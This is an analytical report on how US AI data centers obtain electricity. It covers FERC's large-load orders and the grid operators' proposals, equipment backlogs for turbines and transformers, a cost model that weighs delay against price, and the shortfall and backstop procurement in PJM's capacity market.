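Developers also have to be willing to cut their data centers' power use, which would probably lose them less operating time than waiting for firm service. Cutting 0.5% of yearly use for seven years loses the equivalent of about 307 hours at full power, or 13 days, while waiting one more year for firm service loses 8,760 hours. But non-firm contracts may not guarantee that cuts stay within 0.5%. A developer would then be accepting an unknown number of interruptions, and a customer who needs computing at all hours may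 not agree to that.

### Trials and contracts

The technology for cutting a data center's power use on demand looks promising but has had only small tests. In Phoenix in 2025, the startup Emerald AI worked with Oracle and Nvidia to cut the power use of 256 GPUs by 25% for three hours while demand on the local grid was high. The software slowed or paused only work that could wait, and Colangelo and colleagues reported in *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (2025) that the computing jobs stayed within agreed performance limits. The trial showed that the method works on real AI jobs, but the cluster drew well under 1 MW, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a gigawatt campus. Emerald AI and Nvidia have since announced a 96 MW data center in Virginia based on the same approach.

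Google signed agreements with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority in August 2025 to reduce its AI computing when their grids are under strain. It can delay some jobs and move others to different sites. A company that rents its chips to others has less freedom, because its customers decide what runs and when.

In 2026 regulators and grid operators moved from individual deals to general rules. SPP's non-firm service for large loads took effect on July 1, and the other big grid operators had to respond to FERC on the subject by November.

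### FERC's six orders

On June 18, 2026, FERC issued separate orders to the six regional grid operators it regulates: PJM, SPP, ISO New England, the Midcontinent operator MISO, New York's NYISO and California's CAISO. The operators and their member utilities together serve nearly two-thirds of the country's electricity demand. The "show cause" orders required each operator to explain why its rules were lawful without clear provisions for large loads, or to propose changes. FERC initially gave them 60 days and allowed them to ask for up to 90 more.

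The orders cover five subjects: application and study procedures, protecting other customers from the cost of upgrades, data centers attached directly to power plants, service for customers willing to cut their use, and studies of plants built to serve nearby loads. FERC suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer with peak demand of at least 50 megawatts, connected at more than 69 kilovolts.

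Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC in October 2025 to consider national rules for loads starting at 20 MW. Wilson and Li argue that FERC's narrower approach should stand up better to legal challenges from states, because FERC already regulates these grid operators. States still control retail electricity sales and where developers can build. Utilities outside the six regions don't have to do anything for now, although FERC's chairman has left open the possibility of a later national rule, according to Steptoe's *Accelerating grid access for large loads*.

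All six grid operators have now filed proposals. The summary below draws mainly on Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026).

| Grid operator | Study process for large loads | Flexible service proposed or in use |
|---|---|---|
| PJM | Loads and power plants together, in 12 months | Three services for customers that limit their use of the grid |
| SPP | Existing large-load study, with additions | Non-firm for up to 7 years; new price-based service for 1 to 10 years |
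| ISO New England | 90 days, unless extra analysis is needed | Interim and non-firm service, with cuts when local prices pass $250 per megawatt-hour |
| NYISO | New procedures for loads of 50 MW or more | Non-firm and zero-withdrawal service |
| MISO | Changes spread over several filings | Service with a price trigger |
| CAISO | Local utilities remain in charge | Interim flexible connection |

In July, all six grid operators told FERC that their existing markets and planning were adequate in the near term but needed new tools for large loads, according to a summary for NEPOOL, the association of New England's electricity market participants. By November, PJM was describing an "ongoing shortfall" in new generation.

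### PJM's single study

PJM now runs three full system studies in each cycle for power plants and handles large loads through other processes. Its proposal would study both in one 12-month process, with two quick rounds of analysis followed by a single full study. The quick rounds would give developers an early idea of costs before they commit large sums. Studying plants and loads together can also reduce construction. If a new plant and a new data center are close together, much of the power never has to cross the wider grid, and an upgrade that either would need alone may be unnecessary.

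PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026) compares the plan's 12-month study with a current projection of two years. PJM expects to accept the first applications in late November 2027, so the first studies would finish around the end of 2028. Construction comes after that, and the wait for a large gas turbine is already far longer than the study. For many projects, finishing the study a year sooner would just mean a longer wait for equipment.

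PJM would also add three services that came from an earlier dispute over co-location. A co-located data center connects directly to a power plant, on the plant's side of the grid connection. In December 2025, FERC found that PJM's rules for these arrangements were too unclear and required PJM to offer an interim service while upgrades are under construction, a "firm contract demand" service for a fixed amount of grid power, and a non-firm version.

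Perkins Coie's *FERC Orders PJM To Revise Tariff To Accommodate Co-Located Load Arrangement* (2026) gives the example of a 1,000 MW data center beside a 900 MW plant. The data center could buy 100 MW of firm service from the grid and take the rest from the plant, and PJM would plan lines and capacity for only 100 MW. This works only if the data center cuts its use when the plant fails, because otherwise the grid suddenly has to supply 900 MW that PJM didn't plan for.

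For the same reason, PJM would let a customer subtract at most 50 MW of on-site generation from its demand when planners calculate its use of the grid. A 300 MW data center with its own 250 MW plant would count as 250 MW rather than 50 MW. FERC exempted certain cogeneration plants, which produce both heat and electricity, where the customer's demand stops if the plant does, such as a plant that supplies a factory with steam it needs to operate, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (2026).

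Customers on PJM's proposed services would have to show that they can reduce their use within five minutes of an instruction. A first failure would bring a 120-day suspension, and a second would end the service. A data center shut down completely by a suspension would lose 2,880 hours of computing, about 66 times the annual loss in the Duke study's 0.5% scenario. Operators will probably want batteries or on-site generators as well as software that slows the chips. FERC hasn't yet ruled on the proposal, and in October it rejected most of a separate PJM plan for curtailing large loads (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

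### SPP's seven-year bridge

SPP's existing non-firm service gives a large load whatever power is available until the load's transmission upgrades and dedicated power supply are ready. SPP limits the service to seven years to push customers to arrange firm service. The longest current waits for a large gas turbine are also about seven years, so a customer who orders one late could reach that limit before the plant is working.

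The new price-based service would suit far fewer data centers. SPP would cut these customers' power to zero whenever the local price passed $25 per megawatt-hour, a level wholesale prices often exceed. A customer with expensive AI chips would lose too much computing time, though the service might work for computing that can stop often.

SPP also proposes to limit what other customers together pay for a large load's upgrades to $500,000 per megawatt requested or $25 million, whichever is less. Any load above 50 MW reaches the $25 million limit, so a data center that needs $100 million of upgrades would be responsible for $75 million, whether it asked for 100 MW or 1,000.

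### New England's supply requirement

ISO New England would grant firm service only when grid upgrades are complete and the customer has designated new generating capacity to cover its demand, according to Headwaters Wire's *ISO New England files FERC proposal for large loads like data centers* (2026). This would link the two queues, since a data center couldn't get firm service before its power plant was ready. The data center could use interim service for seven years or until the upgrades are finished, whichever is longer.

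Interim and non-firm customers might have to cut some or all of their electricity use when the local price passes $250 per megawatt-hour. The region's price now reaches that level in about 1% of hours, or 88 hours a year. Cutting all use in those hours would reduce computing by twice as much as in the Duke study's 0.5% scenario, though the loss would still be small. But customers have no guarantee that high prices will stay this rare.

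The new process would start in June 2027. The grid operator plans to file detailed rules on new capacity that year, according to ISO New England's *Large Loads Integration Key Project*, so developers can't yet tell exactly what would satisfy the requirement. New England can be strict because so few data centers are waiting to connect. The same rule would be much harder to introduce in a region that already has many gigawatts of signed agreements.

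### Texas

FERC's orders don't apply to ERCOT, which has its own process. When a customer in its region asks for 75 MW or more, the local transmission company carries out a large-load study, which ERCOT reviews. The study covers line overloads, faults and stability, much like studies elsewhere.

Texas tightened the process in 2025 with Senate Bill 6. Large customers must pay at least $100,000 for the initial study, show that they control the site, and disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. Those that connect after 2025 must also be able to cut their use when ERCOT orders emergency blackouts. So even a customer with an ordinary connection must accept some interruptions, whereas most of the FERC-regulated proposals offer interruptible service as a choice in return for an earlier start.

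ERCOT began working on batch studies of large loads in early 2026. When it studied them one at a time, a change to one project could make the studies of others out of date, as had happened in the older generator queues. ERCOT's practice of connecting first and managing congestion later applies to power plants, so it doesn't by itself let a data center skip the queue.

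## Building new power supply, on and off the grid

A grid connection helps a data center only if power plants can supply the electricity, and AI companies increasingly arrange that supply themselves. Some sign long contracts that pay for new plants on the grid. Others build on-site generation, meaning power plants that serve a data center directly, with or without a grid connection. *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) reports an estimate by the insurance broker Howden that data centers would have to get up to 58% of their power, or about 110 GW, from outside the grid to keep their share of US grid capacity at 5% through 2030. Howden considers that unlikely, and the equipment backlogs support its doubts.

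### Gas turbines

Gas plants can run at any hour and in any weather, so they are usually the first choice for a large site, but they have become expensive. A few years ago, large gas plants cost around $1,000 per kilowatt. SB Energy's $33 billion plant for OpenAI's Ohio campus would cost $3,300 per kilowatt even if it supplied all 10 GW of the campus's new energy infrastructure.

Demand for gas turbines has grown fast. GE Vernova had 62 GW of them under contract in the third quarter of 2025. A year later it had 122 GW, according to Zonebourse's *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street malgré de solides résultats*. In December 2026 its chief executive, Scott Strazik, forecast more than 130 GW by the end of the year and at least 150 GW by the end of 2027, according to Reuters' *GE Vernova prévoit un carnet de commandes dépassant les 250 milliards*. About 90 GW of the 150 would be firm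 orders. The rest would mostly be slot reservations, in which a customer pays to hold a place in the production schedule before committing to buy.

In July, GE Vernova was taking gas turbine reservations for 2031 (Martucci, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, 2026). By December it was selling slots for 2032, and Strazik said that 150 GW under contract would effectively fill the schedule through that year (MarketBeat, *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027*). That fits the company's plan to make 30 GW a year by 2030, at which rate 150 GW would take five years. Its recent output has been much lower. In the quarter it reported in July, it shipped 3 GW and signed contracts for 20 GW (Jaffe, 2026).

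Siemens Energy had a backlog of 69 GW at about the same time, and Mitsubishi had 35 GW of large turbines on order, which brought the total for the three main makers to 220 GW. American customers account for 20–40% of the makers' revenue. If they account for the same share of these worldwide orders, the US share is 44–88 GW, and utilities and factories will take some of that. Siemens Energy thinks high demand could last through 2035 (Penrod, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*, 2026). The shortage has also drawn the Italian manufacturer Ansaldo back into the US market (Patel, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market as Equipment Crunch Widens*, 2026).

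### Why manufacturers don't expand faster

Turbine makers have seen a boom in orders collapse before. Between 1999 and 2004, American developers built more than 200 GW of gas plants, including roughly 60 GW in 2002. Many developers had no long-term buyers for their electricity and were counting on high market prices. The new plants helped push those prices down, Enron's collapse in late 2001 scared off lenders, and natural gas then became more expensive. Developers canceled turbine orders, and several large plant owners went bankrupt, including Mirant and NRG in 2003 and Calpine in 2005.

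A second slump followed in the 2010s. In late 2017, Siemens and GE together announced almost 19,000 job cuts within a few weeks. Siemens said at the time that the industry could build about 400 large turbines a year but had demand for only about 110.

Turbine manufacturers that expand too much risk idle factories, while those that expand too little lose some sales but can charge more. GE Vernova's new gas contracts cost customers 10–20% more than those at the end of 2025. The company still expects to have installed, by the end of 2027, about 80% of the machinery it needs to make 30 GW of turbines a year. New machines then take six to twelve months to reach their planned output. Chief executive Scott Strazik hasn't ruled out going beyond 30 GW but told investors that current demand didn't call for additional capital, MarketBeat reported.

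Manufacturers also protect themselves by collecting money early. SoftBank ordered just under 8 GW of equipment from GE Vernova for the Ohio site, and GE Vernova has already collected more than half the contract's value, although deliveries won't pick up until 2028 and 2029. In November 2026, SoftBank recorded a $3.7 billion charge after revising its purchasing plans for data center projects, including the one in Ohio. Strazik said the project was going ahead. If it doesn't, the money already collected will leave GE Vernova in a better position than turbine makers were in 2002.

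Power plant owners have a similar reason to hold back. In Crosier and colleagues' model, each new plant lowers the market price for all plants, including those the investor already owns. An investor who wants the most revenue may therefore stop building while demand is still growing. In their Texas example, wholesale prices would double in ten years, from $30 to $60 per megawatt-hour, if nobody added supply. An AI company that agrees to buy a plant's output at a fixed price for 20 years takes on much of the risk that market prices will fall.

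### Transformers

Transformers raise the voltage of electricity for transmission and lower it again for use. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) describes multi-year backlogs for transformers, for the special steel in their cores and for high-voltage circuit breakers. In mid-2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait at 128 weeks for a large power transformer and 144 weeks for one that connects a power plant to the grid.

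There was little sign of relief in late 2026. In October, GE Vernova agreed to pay $9 billion for Trench, which makes transformer parts such as bushings, the insulated fittings that carry current through a transformer's metal casing. Trench has about $5 billion in backlog and supply agreements, some extending into the 2030s, according to Asianet Newsable's *GE Vernova To Acquire Trench Group For $9B, Raises 2026 Guidance*. GE Vernova also bought the transformer maker Prolec in February, but it doesn't expect its investments in Prolec's factories to increase output much until 2028.

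Going off the grid reduces the need for transformers but doesn't remove it. The generators in a large on-site gas plant typically produce power at 13,000 to 19,000 volts. In the design that Newkirk and colleagues use, one transformer raises the voltage to 34,500 to carry the power across the campus, and others lower the voltage to 480 for the computer halls.

### Solar with batteries

Newkirk and colleagues allow 24 months to permit and build a solar plant with batteries. An industry expert told them that such projects take 18 months on average, and another said that battery deliveries take about 12 months. If trade restrictions forced manufacturers to set up new battery supply chains, deliveries could take 18–36 months. Tariffs and lost tax credits may also raise costs.

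A solar plant on the grid can rely on other plants at night, but an off-grid one has to be big enough to get through long cloudy spells. Newkirk and colleagues calculate that 50,000 H100s in sunny southern California, with a design load of 65 MW, would need 447 MW of solar panels and 264 MW of four-hour batteries. The batteries could carry the full design load for about 16 hours. At $2,275 per kilowatt, their starting figure for solar with storage, the system would cost very roughly $1 billion, or $15,000 per kilowatt of design load, and would need no fuel once built.

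At that ratio, a 1 GW data center would need 6.8 GW of panels on about 28,500 acres, or 45 square miles, more than 30 times the area of the Abilene campus. That is about a sixth of the solar capacity the country installed in 2024. Off-grid solar may be practical for a 100 MW site in the desert, but it seems unlikely to power many gigawatt-scale campuses.

AI companies have so far mostly used solar as part of a larger mix of power sources, as at Stargate's Wisconsin site. Google bought the energy developer Intersect Power, which gives Google its own source of new projects, according to Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026).

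### Small engines and fuel cells

Developers who can't wait for a large turbine often buy gas engines, which work much like car engines but produce a few megawatts each. In September 2026, Anthropic reached a $3.4 billion agreement for Caterpillar generators with up to 1.7 GW of output, according to Legal 500's *The Juice Is Worth The (Mechanical) Squeeze* (2026). That is at least $2,000 per kilowatt, including engineering and construction services. Legal 500 puts the wait for a large turbine at about six years, while Anthropic expects its engines within two years.

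Anthropic could get the engines that soon partly because it took over orders that OnePwr, a Texas company, had placed two years earlier and apparently couldn't finance. If delivery takes the full two years, the engines will arrive four years after the original order. A developer placing a new order could therefore wait longer than Anthropic, and only a few companies can take over an existing order.

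Engines use somewhat more fuel than large turbines. One manufacturer reports an efficiency of about 54% for engines that also recover waste heat. At that efficiency, they burn about 11% more gas than modern turbines for the same electricity. But a plant with many small units needs less spare capacity. At Stargate's Shackelford County site, for example, losing one of the 620 engines would barely reduce the plant's output.

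Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it. They come in small modules that a developer can install in months, but they cost more than engines. In January 2026 the utility American Electric Power agreed to buy up to 900 MW of them from Bloom Energy for $2.65 billion, or about $3,000 per kilowatt. Bloom, the main American maker, planned to have the capacity to produce 2 GW a year by the end of 2026. The 2.2 GW of fuel cells planned for Stargate's New Mexico site could alone take more than a year of that output.

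### Nuclear power

Restarting a closed reactor is the fastest way to get more nuclear power. In September 2024, Microsoft signed a 20-year contract for the output of an 835 MW reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which had closed in 2019. The owner, Constellation, estimated that the restart would cost $1.6 billion, or about $1,900 per kilowatt, and later moved the planned date up from 2028 to 2027. Google made a similar agreement for the 615 MW Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, which its owner plans to restart in early 2029. Very few other closed reactors are in good enough condition to restart. These two and the Palisades plant in Michigan add up to about 2.2 GW, a little more than one large AI campus needs.

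Some nuclear deals add almost no electricity. Meta agreed in 2025 to pay for the output of the Clinton plant in Illinois for 20 years, which helps keep an existing reactor open. That is useful if the plant would otherwise have closed, but it adds little new supply to meet Meta's growing demand.

New reactors will come too late for the current wave of data center construction. The last two large ones, at Vogtle in Georgia, took about a decade to build and cost around $35 billion for 2.2 GW, or $16,000 per kilowatt. Technology companies have put more hope in small modular reactors, which would be built largely in factories. Google's agreement with Kairos Power covers 500 MW by 2035, with the first reactor due in 2030. Legal 500 expects small reactors to take another five to ten years even with faster permitting.

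### What a delay costs

Comparing these options only by the price of their electricity leaves out how long each takes. Newkirk and colleagues developed a way to count both. They start from the levelized cost of energy, which is the total lifetime cost of a power supply divided by the energy it delivers, with future costs and energy discounted. They then add the value of the computing that the data center could have done while it waited for power:

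speed-adjusted cost = Σ [(capital + operating + lost computing) ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ⁺⁰·⁵] ÷ Σ [energy delivered ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ⁺⁰·⁵]

lost computing in a year = idle hours × number of chips × rent per chip-hour

Here t is the year and r is the discount rate, set at 7%. The extra half year places each year's costs at mid-year. For the rent they use $2.40 an hour, the market rate for an H100 in May 2025. They consider this a reasonable minimum for the chip's value because a company that got less from its own work could rent the chip out instead.

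For a site with 100,000 H100s, a year's delay costs:

100,000 × 8,760 × $2.40 ≈ $2.1 billion

The site has a design load of 131 MW, so it would use at most 1.15 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Paying an extra 20 cents per kilowatt-hour would add about $0.23 billion a year, or closer to $0.18 billion at the site's average load. Over 25 years, discounted at 7%, the extra cost comes to roughly $2.0–2.7 billion. A developer should therefore accept paying 20 cents more per kilowatt-hour for the life of the site if doing so lets it open somewhat more than a year earlier.

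Newkirk and colleagues compared four power supplies at 4,317 locations across the continental United States: the grid, an off-grid gas turbine plant with diesel backup, and two versions of off-grid solar with batteries. One solar version uses alternating current (AC), like the grid, and the other uses direct current (DC) throughout. Solar panels, batteries and chips all work on DC, so the DC version avoids converting the power to AC and back, which lowers its cost by an average of 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 18%.

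They allow two years for solar. For gas, they assume that the turbine arrives after 36 months and that 30% of a 40-month construction job has to wait for it:

36 + 0.3 × 40 = 48 months

Newkirk and colleagues put the wait for a grid connection at 2.5 to 5 years, depending on the state. They lacked data on waits for data centers, so they used those for power plants. This is a weak point, since data centers and power plants wait in separate queues.

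Before counting delays, the grid is usually the cheapest source of power. Grid power costs 5.5 cents per kilowatt-hour in Houston, while off-grid DC solar costs 27 cents in West Texas. The cost of solar depends more on sunlight during a site's worst five days than over the whole year. Solar costs 21 cents at a site in Colorado and 61 cents at a foggy one in northern California, though both get about the same annual sunlight. Counting the computing lost to delays changes the ranking in most places.

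| Lowest speed-adjusted cost | Share of locations if gas takes 4 years | Share if gas takes 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| DC solar with batteries | 84.9% | 55.6% |
| Grid | About 15% | 9.2% |
| Gas turbines | Almost none | 35.2% |

The grid is still the best option where power is cheap and connection is quick. East Texas and Georgia have industrial power for under 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and connection waits of about three years, and Maine has the shortest wait in the country. Few results are close, and in the four-year case the best two options are within a cent of each other in only 3.5% of locations.

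By late 2026, the assumed wait for a turbine was optimistic. With a six-year wait, the whole plant would take seven years by the same calculation. The three-year estimate now applies to developers who already have a place in a manufacturer's schedule.

### How well the result holds up

The model leaves out gas engines and fuel cells, a serious omission because these are what AI companies have been buying. Rabobank gives a range of 10–16.5 cents per kilowatt-hour for on-site power. An engine plant at that price, running within two years, would beat 27-cent solar in West Texas by the model's own method. The 85% figure is therefore better evidence that developers are right to pay a lot for speed than that solar is the best choice in most of the country.

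The rent an H100 earns matters just as much. Newkirk and colleagues calculate that a company would be indifferent between DC solar and the grid at a median rent of $1.61 an hour across locations. If rents fell 20% a year, an H100 would earn $1.54 an hour by the time a two-year solar project was finished, and the grid would be the better choice in more than half of locations. But H100 rents rose in 2026, and an operator opening a site in two years would probably fill it with newer chips. A B200 does about 60% more computing per watt than an H100, so a site's income could stay steady even if the rent for each model of chip falls.

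Using the full rent also overstates the loss for a company that can postpone buying its chips. If a chip and its share of the server cost $35,000 and last five years, they cost 80 cents an hour. A company that buys them a year later therefore loses about $1.60 an hour of net income, almost exactly the median break-even. But a leading AI developer may value an hour of computing at well over the $2.40 rent, because it can lose customers if a model is late.

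A company with several sites might also send the chips elsewhere. If all its powered buildings are full, it can't, and the delay costs as much as estimated in the model. If chips are scarcer than power, as they were for many companies in 2026, another site can probably use them and the company loses much less. Newkirk and colleagues acknowledge that finishing the power supply early is also worth less if the chips arrive late. For example, if a developer's chips arrive after three years, a solar plant that takes two years to build gains only one year over a grid connection that takes four.

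The solar systems in the model also meet the data center's full demand in 99% of hours, which leaves up to 88 hours a year with too little power. A training run can pause and resume, but companies that serve customers around the clock usually promise at least 99.9% uptime. Newkirk and colleagues find that going from 90% to 99% is worth about 20 cents per kilowatt-hour in extra computing, while going from 99% to 99.9% is worth only about a tenth of that and doesn't justify the extra panels and batteries anywhere. They size each system for a typical year of weather, and sizing it for actual years from 2010 to 2023 instead raises the average cost by a median of 4.5%, with much larger increases for a few very cloudy years.

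The DC design is unproven at this scale as well. Some of its safety equipment isn't yet on the market, and nobody has tested a complete system above 100 MW.

Many developers would rather run on-site generation for a few years and then connect to the grid than commit to one power supply for 25 years. They could then keep the generators as backup or sell them. This favors engines over solar, because a developer can move an engine to the next site but has to recover a solar farm's high upfront cost at the original one.

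## How the largest US grid operator pays for new capacity

PJM, whose region has 67 million people, uses a capacity market to encourage companies to build power plants and keep them running. Through this market, plant owners earn money for being available when demand peaks, on top of what they earn by selling electricity. The capacity price is now about 11 times what it was for 2024/2025, yet PJM's last two auctions each secured less capacity than it needs.

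### How the auction works

PJM forecasts peak demand for a delivery year, which runs from June through May, and calculates how much capacity would limit shortages to about one in ten years. It counts only unforced capacity, its term for the dependable part of each plant's output. For 2028/2029, PJM needed 156,013 MW.

Plant owners offer their capacity at a price per megawatt per day. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first, and every accepted plant receives the price of the most expensive offer PJM needs. The companies that supply electricity to homes and businesses pay that price and pass on the cost. PJM also caps offers from existing plants, because a few large owners could otherwise push up the price.

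PJM normally holds the auction more than three years before the delivery year, so developers have time to build. It has fallen behind schedule and held the July 2026 auction only 23 months ahead.

A few extra gigawatts of demand can be very expensive under these rules. Suppose that plants in a region offer 95 GW at $50 per megawatt-day or less, another 3 GW at $100, and another 3 GW at $200. If the region needs 97 GW, the price is $100 and customers pay:

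97,000 × $100 × 365 ≈ $3.5 billion a year

If new data centers raise the requirement to 100 GW, the grid operator has to accept some of the $200 offers, and every plant gets $200:

100,000 × $200 × 365 = $7.3 billion a year

Demand has risen by 3% and the cost has more than doubled. Only about $0.2 billion of the increase pays for the extra 3 GW. The rest goes to plants that would have sold their capacity for half as much. PJM's real demand curve reduces this effect a little, because PJM buys less when capacity is expensive.

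### Prices, shortfalls and the cap

The figures below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The reserve margin is the capacity above forecast peak demand.

| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Total | Reserve margin (target) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/2025 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | 20.4% (17.7%) | None |
| 2025/2026 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 18.5% (17.8%) | None |
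| 2026/2027 | $329.17, at the cap | $16.1 billion | 18.9% (18.6%) | None |
| 2027/2028 | $333.44, at the cap | $16.4 billion | 14.9% (20.0%) | 6,516 MW |
| 2028/2029 | $325.00, at the cap | $16.4 billion | 14.7% (20.0%) | 6,831 MW |

The price jumped for 2025/2026 because spare capacity had almost disappeared. Unsold offers from power plants and flexible customers fell from 8,530 MW in the previous auction to 1,020 MW. Part of that drop occurred because PJM had adopted a stricter method for counting how much capacity each plant provides. Dominion's territory, which includes the Northern Virginia data centers, also rejoined the auction that year, so the two auctions' totals aren't fully comparable.

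The July 2026 auction brought in 525 MW of new plants and upgrades, less than a tenth of the shortfall. PJM (2026) said it would have to operate with slimmer reserves and more risk, but the shortfall doesn't make blackouts certain.

Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, filed a complaint about the auction rules with FERC in December 2024, after the first big price increase. Shapiro and PJM settled on a cap of about $325 and a floor of about $175 for two auctions. PJM has since extended both to four auctions, in coordination with the governors of all 13 states.

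### How much of the cost comes from data centers

Joseph Bowring, whose firm Monitoring Analytics is PJM's independent market monitor, attributes $6.3 billion (38%) of the July auction's $16.4 billion to data centers. Phillips cautions in *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere* that the estimate was preliminary and that Bowring has argued for a separate auction for data centers. Even if the estimate is right, the remaining $10.1 billion is more than four times the total for 2024/2025. Dominion's return explains some, but not most, of that increase.

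Power producers tend to blame low prices in the past. An industry statement from July 2025, pv magazine USA's *PJM Auction Results Deliver Clear Market Signal*, said years of artificially low prices had discouraged new plants. About 15 GW of generation has also retired since 2022, according to T&D World's *PJM Board Seeks FERC Approval on Data Center Curtailments*. These explanations are compatible with Bowring's. Retirements removed the spare capacity, so the next few gigawatts were expensive when new data centers arrived. In an auction with one price, removing 3 GW of any other demand would save as much as removing 3 GW of data centers. The case for blaming data centers is that they account for nearly all the growth in demand.

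PJM also buys capacity for data centers that don't exist yet, so its forecasts affect what everyone pays. R Street Institute's *A Tale of Two Electricity Forecasts* urges PJM to more carefully check the large loads that utilities add to its forecasts. When PJM lowered its near-term forecast before the July auction, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said projects were late but demand hadn't weakened, Utility Dive reported. They expected the shortfall to shrink by 3–4 GW in the next two auctions, but it grew slightly in July.

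### The backstop procurement

In January 2026, the White House and the governors of all 13 PJM states signed six principles for PJM, including a call for a special auction by September, according to Mondaq's *PJM Takes A Step Forward In Dealing With Capacity Shortfall*. In June, PJM and its stakeholders voted on 24 proposals for buying extra capacity and for connecting large loads before there was enough supply. Only one proposal, from the Data Center Coalition and a group of utilities, got two-thirds support. Under that proposal, large customers and electricity suppliers would tell PJM how much capacity to buy for them.

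PJM's board settled on a one-time Reliability Backstop Procurement of up to 6,831 MW of new capacity. PJM's *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026) says the target would fall as data centers and utilities arranged new supply for themselves, so that PJM wouldn't buy capacity twice for the same load. Plants would get commitments of up to 15 years and have to be in service by the 2032/2033 delivery year. Each would receive the price it bid, and the average price couldn't exceed $555 per megawatt-day, according to National Law Review.

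Paying each plant its own bid is much cheaper for customers than raising the regular auction price to the same level. If the procurement bought the full amount at its maximum average price, customers would pay:

6,831 × $555 × 365 ≈ $1.4 billion a year

Without a cap, the July auction's price would also have been about $555. PJM estimates that this would have cost another $13.3 billion for the year, because existing plants would have received the higher price too. The Energy News Beat's *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant* puts the procurement's maximum cost at about $20.8 billion over 15 years, before subtracting what the new plants would earn in regular auctions.

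Customers would have to keep paying even if the expected data centers never opened. Joint Consumer Advocates' *PJM Reliability Backstop Procurement Comments* objected to an early version of the plan because existing customers would bear that risk and pay for supply that data centers needed.

On September 29, the day before bidding was due to open, FERC accepted the basic design but suspended the plan for five months. It doubted that PJM's method would assign costs to the areas whose growth had caused them, because some large loads were already in the baseline forecast and might not count as growth. It also questioned the rules for utilities that leave PJM and the requirement that electricity suppliers post collateral of $1.5 million per megawatt, which is more than seven years of payments at the maximum average price.

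FERC's chair called the situation a "mess," according to Howland's *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* (2026). Shares in the power producers Constellation and NRG fell the next day, and Asianet Newsable's *CEG, NRG, TLN Stocks In Spotlight* quoted an analyst on the "renewed (and acute) uncertainty" the companies involved face. Howland's *DOE Presses PJM On Ratepayer Protections From Large Load Costs* (2026) reports that the Energy Department then told FERC that large loads must pay for the generation they need, apparently its first such statement to FERC in at least five years.

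PJM filed an amended plan on October 29. It would divide the cost among local areas based on how much their large loads are forecast to grow from the actual summer peak of 2026 to 2028/2029. PJM also lowered the collateral and dropped an exemption for some municipal and cooperative utilities. Bidding would open on March 1, 2027, with results on May 10, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026). PJM originally planned to have results by December 2026.

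Turbine makers are selling delivery slots for 2032, so a developer who waits for the procurement results before ordering a large gas turbine would probably miss the deadline. The procurement therefore favors developers who already hold a slot or who plan to build something that takes less time, such as batteries. Few new gas plants could be ready by 2028/2029, the year of the shortfall.

PJM will also recalculate the target, which may be very small. After utilities lowered their forecasts for large loads, Jefferies estimated that PJM might buy as little as 630 MW, according to Howland's *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026). The amended plan gives utilities a reason to forecast cautiously, because an area that reports more firm growth pays a larger share of the cost. If the lower forecasts are right, much of the 6,831 MW shortfall came from data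 centers that won't be running in time. Customers will still pay the July price, which PJM set using the higher forecast.

### The rejected curtailment plan

PJM also proposed to connect new data centers before there was enough supply. The plan covered new loads of 50 MW or more that hadn't arranged enough capacity of their own by June 2027. In a shortage, PJM would have reduced their power use before using its other emergency measures, and local utilities would have worked with states to set compensation, according to Mondaq's *PJM Board Directs FERC Filing On Reliability Backstop Procurement*.

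FERC rejected most of this plan on October 9, saying it intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory, Howland reported. It did let PJM create a registry of large loads, which helps with forecasting but gives PJM no power to cut anyone off. FERC commissioner David Rosner agreed that data centers without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers, but said state regulators have to set those rules, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*.

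PJM can't count on keeping large loads off the grid either. In March, FERC denied Bowring's complaint, which asked it to rule that PJM may refuse large loads it can't serve reliably, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026). PJM proposed interruptible services in November, alongside its faster study process, but they would help only if data centers chose them. During a shortage, a data center with firm service would have the same claim to power as a hospital unless its state decided otherwise.

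### Whether the cap protects customers or deters builders

The cap has saved customers money so far. When PJM reran the July auction without the cap or the floor, the price was $554.72 per megawatt-day in most of the region and $776.69 in northern Illinois. The total cost rose from $16.4 billion to $29.7 billion, for only 77 MW more capacity. Actual savings on bills are smaller than the difference, because some suppliers own plants or have contracts that protect them from auction prices.

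The simulation can't show whether the cap deters new plants, because it uses only the offers that owners made and leaves out any developer who decided not to build because of the cap. PJM itself warns that the cap can reduce investment.

The capacity price could greatly affect a new plant's income. Suppose a gas plant costs $2,000 per kilowatt to build. To recover that over 15 years at 8% interest, the owner needs about $234 per kilowatt a year. PJM credits its benchmark gas turbine with 79% of its rated output. With that credit, the owner would receive $94 per kilowatt a year at a capacity price of $325 per megawatt-day, or $160 at $555. The rest would have to come from selling electricity.

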